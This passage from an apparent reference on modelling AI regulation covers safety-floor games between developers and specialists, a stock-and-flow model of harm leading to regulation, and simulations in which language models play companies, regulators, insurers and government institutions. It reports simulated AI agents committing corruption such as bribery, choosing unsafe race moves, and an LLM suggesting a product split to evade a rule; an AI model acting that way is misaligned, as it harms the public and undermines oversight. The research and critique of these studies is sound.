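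In their example, one developer supplies three specialists, and the regulator sets a floor of 1.2 for the specialists alone:

1. The regulator announces that each finished product must have a safety level of at least 1.2. It asks nothing of the developer.
2. The developer works out that the specialists will have to reach 1.2 to sell their products, even if they start from a less safe system.
3. The developer therefore spends less on safety and leaves more of the work to the specialists.
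4. The specialists bring their products up to the floor and have no incentive to go further.
5. Two of the three products end up less safe than they would have been without the rule. The total safety of the three products also falls.

A revised version of the paper compares the developer's system to a base camp from which the specialists climb. The developer can set the camp lower because it knows the specialists have to reach the required height anyway. In that version's example, all three products become less safe.

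A simpler case shows why this pays. Suppose there is one specialist and customers care only about safety. The companies split the revenue equally, which equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each company earns half the revenue minus its cost, or 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

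Now suppose the specialist has to reach a safety floor of 0.49. The developer could go on as before and earn 0.1875. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49. This costs the specialist about 0.240, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it goes ahead. The developer also receives 0.245 and has no costs. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

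Applying the same formulas to other rules gives the following results:

| Floor | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 for specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 for specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
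| 0.50 for developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.30 has no effect because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. The harmful floors are between 0.375 and 0.5, and the lowest of them do the most damage. A regulator could easily choose one of these by writing existing practice into law with a small allowance for companies that fall short.

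Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist lowers safety whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A floor can also lower safety when the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces it. In the first version's examples, the range of harmful floors was wider when the developer received a larger share.

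### Stronger and better-placed rules

A floor above the unregulated level can't reduce safety as long as both companies stay in the market. In the table, a floor of 1 for the specialist alone doubles the product's safety. But the developer adds just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, so the specialist makes no profit. A real specialist in that position might withdraw at the first unexpected cost. A much higher floor would make both companies withdraw.

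A floor for the developer alone never backfires in the model. It raises safety to 0.75 in the table, but it reduces the developer's profit and increases the specialist's. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety is 1 and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. In the example with three specialists, where the specialists' floor is 1.2, adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer makes the least safe product safer and prevents the backfiring.

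The companies can't reach this outcome through promises alone. If the developer added 0.5 as agreed, the specialist would earn 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised, but 0.31 by adding only 0.25. The developer expects the specialist to break the promise, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. A rule that applies to both removes this problem. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

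These results assume that safety is a single quantity a regulator can measure, and that a specialist can only add to it. The revised version acknowledges that adapting a model can weaken its existing safeguards. A rule on the developer alone might therefore protect users less than the table suggests, because the specialist could undo part of the developer's safety work.

### Solving a game and running one

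Laufer and colleagues solve their game backwards. They find the specialist's best response to every choice the developer could make, then the developer's best choice given those responses. In the revised version, they do this for 105,651 pairs of floors. They call these games "simulated", but each one is a calculation of where two well-informed companies would end up, with nothing happening over time.

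This method can give exact thresholds and prove a result for a whole class of costs and revenues, whereas a simulation only covers the values that someone has tried. But the method doesn't show how companies reach the outcome or how long they take.

A simulation can show whether the shares of each strategy settle over time, as in the game with a reward for catching unsafe developers. If all users are trusting, nobody in that game gains by switching strategy when two thirds of developers are safe and a third of regulators enforce. The equations for very large populations have the same balance point, but the shares of each strategy circle around it without settling. A government that knew only the balance point might mistake a year with few unsafe products for lasting success.

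Laufer and colleagues' result depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Under a floor of 0.40 for the specialist, the developer's profit falls from 0.188 to 0.185 if it reduces its contribution from 0.25 to 0.20, and to 0.178 if it goes down to 0.15. Profit rises above its original level only when the contribution drops below about 0.11. A developer that calculates the specialist's response would cut its contribution to zero, but one that learns by making small cuts would find the first ones unprofitable and stop. The regulator might therefore see no harm from its rule for years, until one developer made the larger cut and others copied it.

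## AI capability, public harm and regulation as stocks and flows

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the regulator announces its rule before the companies invest. Real regulators often act only after someone has been harmed, and their rules may take years to arrive. In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), Will Petillo and colleagues use stocks and flows to model how harm leads to regulation, which then slows AI development. They built the model in Insight Maker, a web tool for drawing and running such models, at AI Safety Camp, an online programme that ran from January to April 2026.

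The project's stated aim was to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, and to advise PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, and its allies on strategy. The plan used the treaty as a focal point without assuming it was the best policy. The model's settings are adjustable so that activists and policymakers can enter their own beliefs and see whether the results change.

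### Three layers and four loops

The model has three layers. The reality layer contains the technical progress and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into the perception layer, which covers the harms AI is doing now and those it may do later. Perception feeds into the response layer, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape national and international regulation. Regulation then limits growth in the reality layer.

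Four feedback loops run through these layers. The simplest is capability growth, in which better AI provides better research tools and attracts investment, both of which lead to better AI.

The safety research loop is meant to balance it. More capable AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, so their absolute ability to control AI improves. But the systems they have to control also become more powerful, so their ability to control the AI that exists, which Petillo and colleagues call applied control capacity, may fall even while the research is going well.

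In the third loop, growing capability causes harm, harm causes public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that limits capability. Activists speed up this process and vested interests obstruct it, and their contest forms the fourth loop. The fourth loop can reinforce growth, because an economy that depends on AI funds lobbying against a pause, which allows more growth and more dependence. Companies can also reduce the pressure on them without reducing the danger. They may make voluntary commitments with low standards and check their own compliance, or persuade people that "safety" means low-stakes problems. The developers in Alalawi and colleagues' model can do none of this to their regulators, so the fourth loop covers something the evolutionary games leave out.

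The team first built the model directly in Insight Maker, but this produced detailed subsystems that they couldn't connect. They then wrote plain-English stories about individual feedback loops, checked them against published research, joined the most important ones in a map and finally turned the map into equations. They included a variable only if it helped complete a loop in a story about limits on AI capability.

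### From an incident to a rule

Suppose an AI agent corrupts the patient records of several hospitals. For this to slow AI development, the public has to hear about it and care, and politicians have to respond with a rule that works. Petillo and colleagues stress that every step involves loss and delay. Most of the losses come from their account, but the hospital case and the delays in the table are illustrations.

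| Step | Where the response is lost | Where time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to awareness | Employees who know the cause lack protection as whistleblowers | Investigators trace the fault to the AI agent |
| Awareness to grievance | People take it for an ordinary computer fault | The public notices a pattern only after several incidents |
| Grievance to political pressure | Experts who think the cause is hopeless stop raising the alarm | Campaigners organise |
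| Pressure to political response | Lobbyists resist, and voluntary commitments make a law seem unnecessary | Legislators draft and debate a bill |
| Response to a working limit | Companies can't recall models they have released openly, and training spread over many sites escapes limits on computing power | The regulator hires staff and writes standards |

Losses compound and delays add up along the path from concern to regulation. If each of the five steps passes on 70% of the concern that reaches it, only 17% ends up as regulation. If each step takes four months, regulation arrives after twenty months.

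Petillo and colleagues conclude that removing or shortening any step is valuable. They give the example of transparency bills, such as the proposed US AI Risk Evaluation Act, which may look too mild to matter but could help the government respond faster to a later incident. They think it is even more important to find steps that amplify the response. The public might react more strongly than the incident warrants, perhaps because the incident reveals something about future risks, or politicians might go further than voters demand. In the five-step example, if one step doubled its input instead of losing 30% of it, 48% of the original concern would get through.

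The model uses an incident rate, which represents the harm expected at a given time, rather than following individual incidents, so regulation builds up smoothly. Petillo and colleagues acknowledge that public grievance often grows because of headline events at unpredictable intervals. A legislature that acts only after such events might do nothing for a long time and then pass several rules at once, and the average rate would not show this pattern.

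### How strong the limiter has to be

Petillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model with two main quantities, capacity and a limiter. Capacity drives its own growth, and the limiter grows in response to the gap between the two. They found that capacity levels off only if the gap adds to the limiter faster than it adds to capacity. In their account, the other settings change the timing and the final level but not the shape of the curve.

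The following equations are this reference's reconstruction, and they reproduce the behaviour that Petillo and colleagues describe. Let *K* be capacity, such as AI capability, and *L* the limiter, such as regulation:

*dK/dt* = *a*(*K* − *L*)

*dL/dt* = *b*(*K* − *L*)

With no limiter, capacity grows exponentially at rate *a*. As the limiter approaches capacity, growth slows, and it stops if the two become equal. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap, *G* = *K* − *L*:

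*dG/dt* = (*a* − *b*)*G*

If *b* is greater than *a*, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows linearly. If *b* is smaller, both the gap and capacity grow exponentially.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the limiter gains two units for every unit that capacity gains. If capacity starts at 1 and the limiter at 0, the two become equal once capacity has gained 1 and the limiter has gained 2, so capacity levels off at 2. In general, when the limiter starts at zero, capacity levels off at *b*/(*b* − *a*) times its starting value.

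Being only slightly above the threshold doesn't help much. If *b* is 10% larger than *a*, capacity levels off at 11 times its starting value, and the harm the limiter was supposed to prevent may happen before then.

Losses between an incident and a rule reduce *b*. Suppose *b* would be 3 without these losses. If 17% of the response gets through, *b* is about 0.5, which is the threshold for stopping exponential growth when *a* is 0.5. If one step amplifies the response, as in the earlier example, *b* rises to about 1.4 and capacity levels off at roughly one and a half times its starting value. This supports Petillo and colleagues' emphasis on amplification, since a faster response can't stop exponential growth while *b* is below *a*.

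### What happens when the limiter is late

The reconstruction assumes that the limiter responds at once. We can add a delay τ, so that today's regulation responds to the gap as it was some time ago:

*dL/dt* = *b* × (the gap at time *t* − τ)

The change in the gap is then *a* times the present gap minus *b* times the old one. Mathematicians have studied equations of this form closely. *Universal bifurcation scenarios in delay-differential equations with one delay*, for instance, works out the critical delays (2023) at which they lose stability, and a theorem in *Some stability results for a Fractional Differential Equation with two delays* (2025) gives the same threshold. When *b* is greater than *a*, the gap closes for good only if

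τ < arccos(*a*/*b*) / √(*b*² − *a*²)

At the threshold, the gap oscillates with constant amplitude. Substituting an oscillation of frequency ω into the equation gives cos(ωτ) = *a*/*b* and ω² = *b*² − *a*², which can be solved for the threshold value of τ. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 1.047/0.866, or about 1.2 time units.

Above the threshold, the limiter overcorrects. When it catches up with capacity, it is still responding to the earlier, wider gap, so it keeps tightening and capacity shrinks. It then relaxes too late, capacity grows again, and each swing is larger than the last.

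The next table assumes that regulation starts at zero and stays there until the first delay has passed. All values are this reference's own calculations.

| Delay τ | Capacity when the limiter first catches up | What the equations do next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 (approached gradually) | Capacity stays at 2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | Swings die away and capacity settles at 2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | Swings grow |
| 3 | 17.5 | Swings grow |
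| 4 | 109 | Swings grow |
| 6 | Never catches up | Capacity grows exponentially |

As in the two-equation model of a company's safety margin, the delay doesn't change the resting level. In that model, though, the swings always died away because competitive pressure was constant. In this one, the thing being regulated keeps growing by itself while the regulator waits, and a regulator strong enough to stop it if it responds promptly can fail if it responds late.

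The growing swings depend on capacity being able to shrink. A regulator could perhaps take AI systems out of use, but companies would still know how to build them. If neither capacity nor regulation can ever fall, capacity stays at the level in the middle column once the limiter first catches up. A longer delay raises that final level, and if the delay exceeds about 5.4 time units, the limiter never catches up. At a delay of 6, regulation only lowers capacity's growth rate from 0.5 to about 0.42.

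Even in the version where swings can occur, they wouldn't grow forever in practice. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses a nonlinear model with a similar critical delay. When the delay is just past this critical value, the model repeats a cycle of limited size instead of settling at its equilibrium. A regulator might similarly alternate between periods of crackdown and neglect.

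### Strength and speed

Strengthening the limiter lowers the level at which capacity settles, but it also reduces the delay that the system can tolerate. With *a* at 0.5:

| Limiter strength *b* | Capacity settles at | Delay must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

This doesn't make a weak limiter better. At a delay of 1.5, a limiter of strength 0.55 eventually holds capacity at 11, while one of strength 1 first stops capacity growing at 3.8 and then overcorrects. People worried about a catastrophe at high capacity might well prefer the stronger limiter, but a company trying to plan an investment would strongly dislike it.

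However weak the limiter is, the longest tolerable delay never exceeds 1/*a*, which is 2 in this example. Without a limiter, capacity would double about every 1.4 time units, so this delay is always less than one and a half doubling times. If AI capability doubled every year, a limiter with *b* twice as large as *a* would have to respond within about ten and a half months.

The threshold also depends on the form of the delay. If information reaches the regulator gradually, as it reaches the company in the two-equation model, the average delay has to be below 1/*a*, whatever the strength of the limiter. The figure of 1.2 is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that the response has to keep pace with the growth it is meant to stop. Applying either threshold to a real regulator would require estimating both rates and the delay from recorded events.

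Once there is a delay, the ratio of *b* to *a* no longer determines the shape of the curve by itself, so the calculation qualifies what Petillo and colleagues say about their small model. Their view that amplifying the response matters even more than reducing losses and delays holds while *b* is below *a*. After that, amplifying the response further without speeding it up can make a steady limit unstable, at least where regulators relax their rules after overcorrecting. For example, a legislature might pass a harsh law in anger after an incident and repeal most of it a few years later.

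### Checking a model against intuition

In the main model, Petillo and colleagues put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. This keeps the mathematics simple and lets them combine quantities that have no natural unit, such as public grievance. But there is no record of whether grievance in a given year was 0.3 or 0.6, and how quickly it turns into regulation depends partly on how the modellers defined the scale. For AI capability, 1 means "full AGI", and they say that many of the model's assumptions no longer hold there, although campaigners for a pause are especially interested in what happens close to that point.

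Petillo and colleagues didn't have the time or tools for a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings over reasonable ranges, as the NASA group did in its 200 runs. They call such an analysis the natural next step and say that results that depend on precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error.

For now, the team checks the results mainly against its own sense of what is plausible. If the model produces an outcome they find implausible, they reconsider the logic behind it. They defend this by saying that the subject is too new and complex for a small model based firmly on evidence, and that insight comes from working out the causal structure. The simulation is mainly a check that the structure is consistent. In response to the objection about false precision, they say that building the model made them aware of more unknowns.

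This is persuasive as an account of what the team learned, and the model can also help outsiders. Someone who disagrees with the result can look for the link in the model that produces it, which is hard to do with an essay. Petillo and colleagues describe the model as mainly an educational resource and secondarily a research product, and they invite others to criticise and extend it.

But a team that revises a model until its results seem plausible can't use those results as evidence that its views were right. Another team, convinced that regulation always comes too early and does too much, could use the same procedure to build a model whose results fit that view. The procedure also makes it harder for builders to learn from the model that they are wrong. In NASA's development model, aggressive enforcement of the schedule hardly changed the completion date. Many managers would find that implausible,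 and under Petillo and colleagues' rule they would first doubt the equations. That might be the right place to start, but they would need some evidence besides their intuition to decide when to stop revising the equations.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between countries over AI, combines causal-loop diagrams with hand-drawn curves of how its authors expect things to develop. They presume, for example, that a country's AI resources will grow quickly and then level off as it runs into limits on skilled labour, water and electricity, although foreign resources could prolong the growth. The curves are guesses, not the output of equations, so the diagrams have been tested even less than those of Petillo and colleagues. But because the guesses are recorded, anyone who later builds a runnable version can see where its results differ from them. Modellers who instead check each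 run against their intuition have no such record, and their intuition may shift as they get used to the model.

*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) repeats a long-standing warning in system dynamics that low-quality models are among the greatest threats to wider use of the method, and asks how anyone can know which tests a model has passed when software helped to build it. Some of the field's established tests for building confidence in a model need no data on AI. For example, a modeller can set public grievance to zero and check that regulation driven by grievance stops growing.

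The lack of such testing matters most where Petillo and colleagues rank policies. They suggest that the speed and transparency of the response to incidents are among the strongest influences on governance in the model. That ranking has to rely on the simulation's output, because a causal diagram can't show which influences are strongest. In the reconstruction, the ranking depends on the starting parameter values. If *b* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.5, capacity grows without limit even when the regulator responds instantly, so to limit that growth a transparency law would have to strengthen the response as well as speed it up.

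## Language models playing companies and regulators

Petillo and colleagues had to choose a number for how quickly public grievance turns into regulation. A modeller using language-model agents can leave that number out, because the agent playing the regulator decides when to act. This makes it harder to judge whether a real regulator would do the same.

### How a simulation runs

Most of these simulations repeat the same steps:

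1. The modeller writes a role prompt, which tells the language model whom it is playing, what that player wants and what it may do.
2. A program adds the shared state, such as the round number, each company's progress and everyone's last move.
3. The language model replies with a choice.
4. Another component works out the consequences and updates the state.
5. The program sends the new state to the players, and the next round begins.

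If the players are supposed to move at the same time, the program shows them all the same state and hides their choices until everyone has replied.

The fourth step varies most. An engine is ordinary code that applies fixed rules, for instance by adding up each company's steps and income. A game master is usually another language model, which reads what the players wrote and decides what happens. If a simulated finance ministry announces an audit, an engine needs a rule for audits, while a game master can write what the auditors find.

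The table compares four simulations from 2025 and 2026.

| Simulation | The modellers specify | The language model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation game | Two options per player and all payoffs | Each player's choice |
| AI race | Speeds, payoffs, prize and setback risk | Each player's choice |
| Insurance market | Losses, insurance quotes, contracts and minimum scores for decisions | Scores, choice of AI vendor, bargaining |
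| Government institutions | Roles, aims and powers | Actions in free text and their consequences |

Even in the first two simulations, nobody specifies how the players turn payoffs into choices. The evolutionary models use a formula for this, but here the choices depend on the language model's training, including any text about companies, regulators and games. If the model plays a real company, its training data may include what that company did next, a problem called temporal leakage.

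### GPT-4o and Mistral Large in the regulation game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play Alalawi and colleagues' game between users, developers and regulators. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with the same model playing all three roles in each game. The players couldn't communicate. Enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, and unsafe products either slightly harmed users or still had some value to them.

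Newer models have replaced both, so the older models' choices are mainly of historical interest. The table shows roughly what they chose in single-round games, next to the evolutionary prediction.

| Users can | Cost of enforcement | Prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or reject AI | 0.5 | Usually trust in unsafe, unchecked products | Mostly rejection, with some trust and safety | Similar to GPT-4o |
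| Trust or reject AI | 5 | Usually trust in unsafe, unchecked products | Mostly rejection | Trust, safety and enforcement |
| Check the regulator first, or reject AI | 0.5 | Trust, safety and enforcement | Trust, safety and enforcement | Rejection, no safety or enforcement |
| Check the regulator first, or reject AI | 5 | Rejection, no safety or enforcement | More trust, safety and enforcement than predicted | Rejection, no safety or enforcement |

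In the last row, a regulator facing a safe developer earns 4 − 5 = −1 by enforcing the rules and 0 by doing nothing, yet GPT-4o often enforced them. Mistral Large's choices in the third row are just as hard to explain from the payoffs, at least when unsafe products are still worth something, because a user who checks the regulator first can then never do worse than one who rejects AI.

The results changed again when the same players met for ten rounds. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, even though repetition often helps players cooperate because they can retaliate. Its users' trust stayed low. GPT-4o's choices were closer to the theory than they had been in a single round. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first but recovered after a few rounds.

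Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator. The games were single rounds in which enforcement was cheap, unsafe products were harmful and users could check the regulator. Without personalities, GPT-4o had chosen trust and safety under these conditions. With a personality in the prompt, the most common outcome for both models was nearly always that users rejected AI, developers were unsafe and regulators were lax. The main exceptions occurred with a risk-taking user or a cooperative developer, when users sometimes trusted AI even though the developer and regulator both defected.

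Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up real-world distrust of regulators from their training data, or may be poor at the mathematics. The first explanation could make the simulation more realistic than the theory, while the second would make it less useful. The models' choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Checking whether the model can follow the game

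In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published an audit that tests a model's understanding of a game separately from how it plays. It uses the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tried on people, in which Unsafe moves are faster but can make the winner lose everything. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 41 questions about the game and collected 685 answers to different versions of them. The examples in the table illustrate each type of question.

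| Task | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a payoff | What does Unsafe earn against Safe? | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | Can the loser suffer a setback? | 97.4% |
| Score a finished race | What does each player take home? | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the state | How far has a player moved after one Safe and two Unsafe moves? | 37.0% |
| Update the state | Where will both players be after this round? | 22.2% |
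| Calculate an expected payoff | What is a prize worth with a 40% risk of losing it? | 16.7% |

Qwen could recite the rules of the race but often couldn't apply them. It had trouble reconstructing the current state, but this may do little harm because the program supplies the state during play. Its trouble with expected payoffs seems more serious, because the choice between Safe and Unsafe depends on them.

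Giving the model the result of the calculation raised its accuracy on the questions from 52.1% to 75.6%. Pham and colleagues also gave it a card during play that listed the immediate payoff, progress and risk from each move. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlap, and average earnings hardly changed. The card may have made it more obvious that Unsafe always pays more in the current round.

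They also changed the wording while keeping the game the same. They told the story of the race in eight ways and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, play differed between a story and a plain, abstract version in six comparisons, by up to 34 percentage points over a whole race, but the same comparisons showed no difference when Q meant Safe. The letters carry no information about the game, so a player that understood it would have no reason to play differently when they were swapped.

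However, the model failed the comprehension check for this test, updating the game's state correctly only 12.5% of the time and scoring finished races correctly 17.2% of the time. The experimenters also alternated the two meanings of P and Q between repetitions instead of trying both under identical conditions. The test therefore shows that wording can change how this model plays, but not that wording distorts the choices of a model that passes the check.

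The accuracy figures come from one small model and are no evidence that frontier models make the same mistakes. Anyone planning to use a larger model could ask it the same questions first.

### Seven other models compared with people

Pham and colleagues had seven other models play two-player races, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. People played Unsafe 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was closest at 54%.

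GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but it responded much less to its rival. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in its predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, although it played Unsafe much less often than people did. A modeller who chose a language model for its human-like average would therefore pick one poorly suited to studying a race, where reactions to rivals matter.

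Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences of moves by recording both players' actions and the gap between them in each of the first five rounds. A clustering program then grouped similar sequences without predefined strategies. It found eleven patterns among 760 sequences and left 98 sequences outside any pattern. People showed all eleven patterns, while most of the models described in detail showed only a few. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. However, 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the patterns.

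Part of this contrast comes from the design. The sample had 340 human sequences but only 60 from each model, so people had more chances to show a rare pattern. Sixty sequences from one model are also more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. But a modeller filling an industry with companies would use one language model repeatedly in the same way, and the simulated companies would probably be too alike.

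The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 12% to 15% of rounds whatever the setback risk, while Gemini-3-Flash's rate fell from 100% at a maximum risk of 0.1 to 54% at 0.9. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33% suggests that it rarely played Unsafe at 0.6 either. This pattern is the best policy for two identical players, who together earn more from Safe once the maximum risk exceeds about 0.13. The result doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 worked this out, or that it would play the same way against an unfamiliar player.

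Pham and colleagues told language models to play executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played. A modeller who describes one chief executive as cautious and another as bold therefore decides much of the result in advance.

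### Firms that can insure against AI failures

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms deciding whether to use AI at work. Four AI vendors sell to these firms, and four private insurers cover losses, with a fifth insurer as a last resort. Over 100 rounds covering 300 simulated days, firms whose contracts allow it can adopt or drop AI, renew a contract or buy insurance in each round. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, makes these decisions and plays both sides when a firm bargains with a vendor or an insurer.

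The losses come from a separate experiment in which an AI agent did office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated workspace. Fixed rules turned its failures into sums of money. Yuan and colleagues ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and failures each time. They also ran an insured market in which written rules replaced Qwen's decisions. The table shows averages at the end of the runs.

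| | Qwen, no insurance | Qwen, insurance | Written rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms with insurance | 0% | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies among 300 firms | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

In the first two columns, insurance appears to help AI spread and keep firms solvent. But when the firms followed written rules, the insured market did about as well as Qwen's market without insurance. Yuan and colleagues don't give results for rule-following firms without insurance, so insurance may have helped them as well. Still, much of the benefit seems to depend on firms buying insurance as eagerly as Qwen does. Testing whether real firms would buy as much requires data on their behaviour.

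Yuan and colleagues tested the simulation's validity by looking for known patterns of economic behaviour, but some of their tests only confirm what the code imposes. For example, in their test of limited attention, every firm saw exactly three of the four vendors because the program never shows more than three. They also found that firms reviewed their renewals only when contracts expired, which is the only time the program allows it.

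Other checks are less circular but still hard to interpret. AI use follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does. Qwen scores each possible adoption, and the program accepts the adoption only if its score is above a minimum. One part of that minimum starts at 0.147 and shrinks almost to zero by the last round, so adoption is slow at the start partly by design.

The effect of insurance on adoption is also partly built into the model. The minimum score falls when more of a firm's neighbours use AI, but the program discounts neighbours' adoption, counting it at 80% of its true level without an insurance market and at 83% to 100% with one. Yuan and colleagues varied seven other parts of the model, and insurance increased adoption in all fourteen variations. None of the variations changed this discount or the language model.

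Qwen gave its first answer in a valid format, which the program could read, 99.996% of the time. This is reassuring about the software, but it is weak evidence that Qwen understood the firms' finances. Pham and colleagues' audit of a different model also points to a difference between giving a usable answer and understanding the game.

The simulation also omits some important reactions. Insured firms don't become more careless, and insurers pay valid claims before the program checks for bankruptcy. The vendors' products never change, so an insurer can't push a vendor to make its AI safer. That pressure would be the most relevant part of the feedback loop for an AI company's safety team.

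### Government institutions that write their own actions

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave language models much more freedom. They used Concordia, a framework for simulating social settings in text, to create governments with 21 to 28 institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. Each institution is an agent with its own aims and powers, and describes its actions in ordinary language. A game master passes on messages and decides what happens. The study calls the game master purely reactive, meaning that it doesn't introduce corruption-related events itself.

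The study compares three simplified templates for organising a government, labelled communist, socialist and US federal. They don't represent any real country. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each segment of the transcripts for signs of corruption. A run counts as a governance failure if at least one segment passes the thresholds for severity and confidence.

| Model playing the institutions | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
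|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of a government matters more than which model runs it, at least for models that don't fail every time. The first two rows support this, but the evidence is thin. Each cell has only 8 to 12 runs, so the 30% for GPT-5-mini is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The choice of model also matters a lot. Under the socialist template, the rate is 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for the smallest Qwen model, and the other Qwen models fail every time.

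They also suggest that more capable models can overwhelm the effect of good institutions, since the larger Qwen models mostly failed more often than the smallest. I don't find this convincing, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini failed less often than the Qwen models and are probably at least as capable as a four-billion-parameter model.

To check the judge, at least three people read each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing the judge's verdicts. The readers agreed with each other fairly well. The majority confirmed 82% of the segments the judge had flagged as corrupt, and the judge had flagged 74% of those the majority considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their reported rates are slightly too low.

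That may be true of single segments but not of whole runs, because one false alarm is enough to fail a run. The main comparison has 28,112 segments across 180 runs, an average of roughly 150 per run. If the judge wrongly put 1% of segments above the thresholds, about four in five honest runs would fail. The low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the socialist template suggests that false alarms were much rarer there, but they may be more common in transcripts that often mention bribes or audits.

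The judge may also be counting descriptions of corruption as corrupt acts. One of the study's examples of bribery is "Black market fuel syndicates bribe transport officers and divert shipments." An institution could write this sentence while reporting a crime or inventing a crisis, without doing anything corrupt itself. This problem doesn't arise in the race game, where an Unsafe move is unambiguous, but a judge reading free text has to separate what an agent does from what it describes.

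Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru found a similar pattern in further runs with GPT-5-mini after removing the political labels, so the labels alone probably don't explain the results. They have not yet reproduced the results in another framework, and the game master may have influenced them. They also say that light safeguards reduced corruption in some settings, but their table of safeguard tests lists every one as not run, including the test of a written charter against bribery.

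### When free text is worth the trouble

In Alalawi and colleagues' equations, a regulator stops enforcing the rules because this saves it 0.5 in payoff. Anyone who doubts the result can test it by changing that number. When GPT-4o plays the regulator, changing the number also changes the prompt, and GPT-4o may react to the new wording in ways unrelated to the payoff. The equations are usually the better tool for questions that fit into a payoff table, such as whether a larger fine deters unsafe products.

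Language models have a clearer advantage when simulating jobs that AI agents will actually do. If a government planned to let AI agents approve contracts, it would want to see how they behaved under its own procedures. The simulation would then test the agents themselves, rather than use a language model to stand in for a person or a company. Officials would still need many runs and a reliable way of recognising misconduct, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model.

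Free text can also help modellers find moves they hadn't thought of. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer facing a safety rule can only choose how much to invest. A language model playing that developer might suggest splitting a product in two so that neither half falls under the rule. The language model doesn't have to behave like a typical developer for this to be useful, because a lawyer can check whether the loophole exists. The modeller can then add the move to an ordinary game and calculate when the developer would benefit from it.

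Predicting how often real companies would use the loophole is much harder, because the answer depends on how closely the language model's choices resemble theirs. Yuan and colleagues' comparison with written rules is a useful safeguard because it keeps the market the same and changes only how decisions are made. A large difference shows where the result depends on the language model. Running the same market with several language models would show how much it depends on a particular one. Agreement among them would make the result more credible, but they could still share a mistake, since language models learn from much of the same text.

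## Scoring simulated policy against the public record

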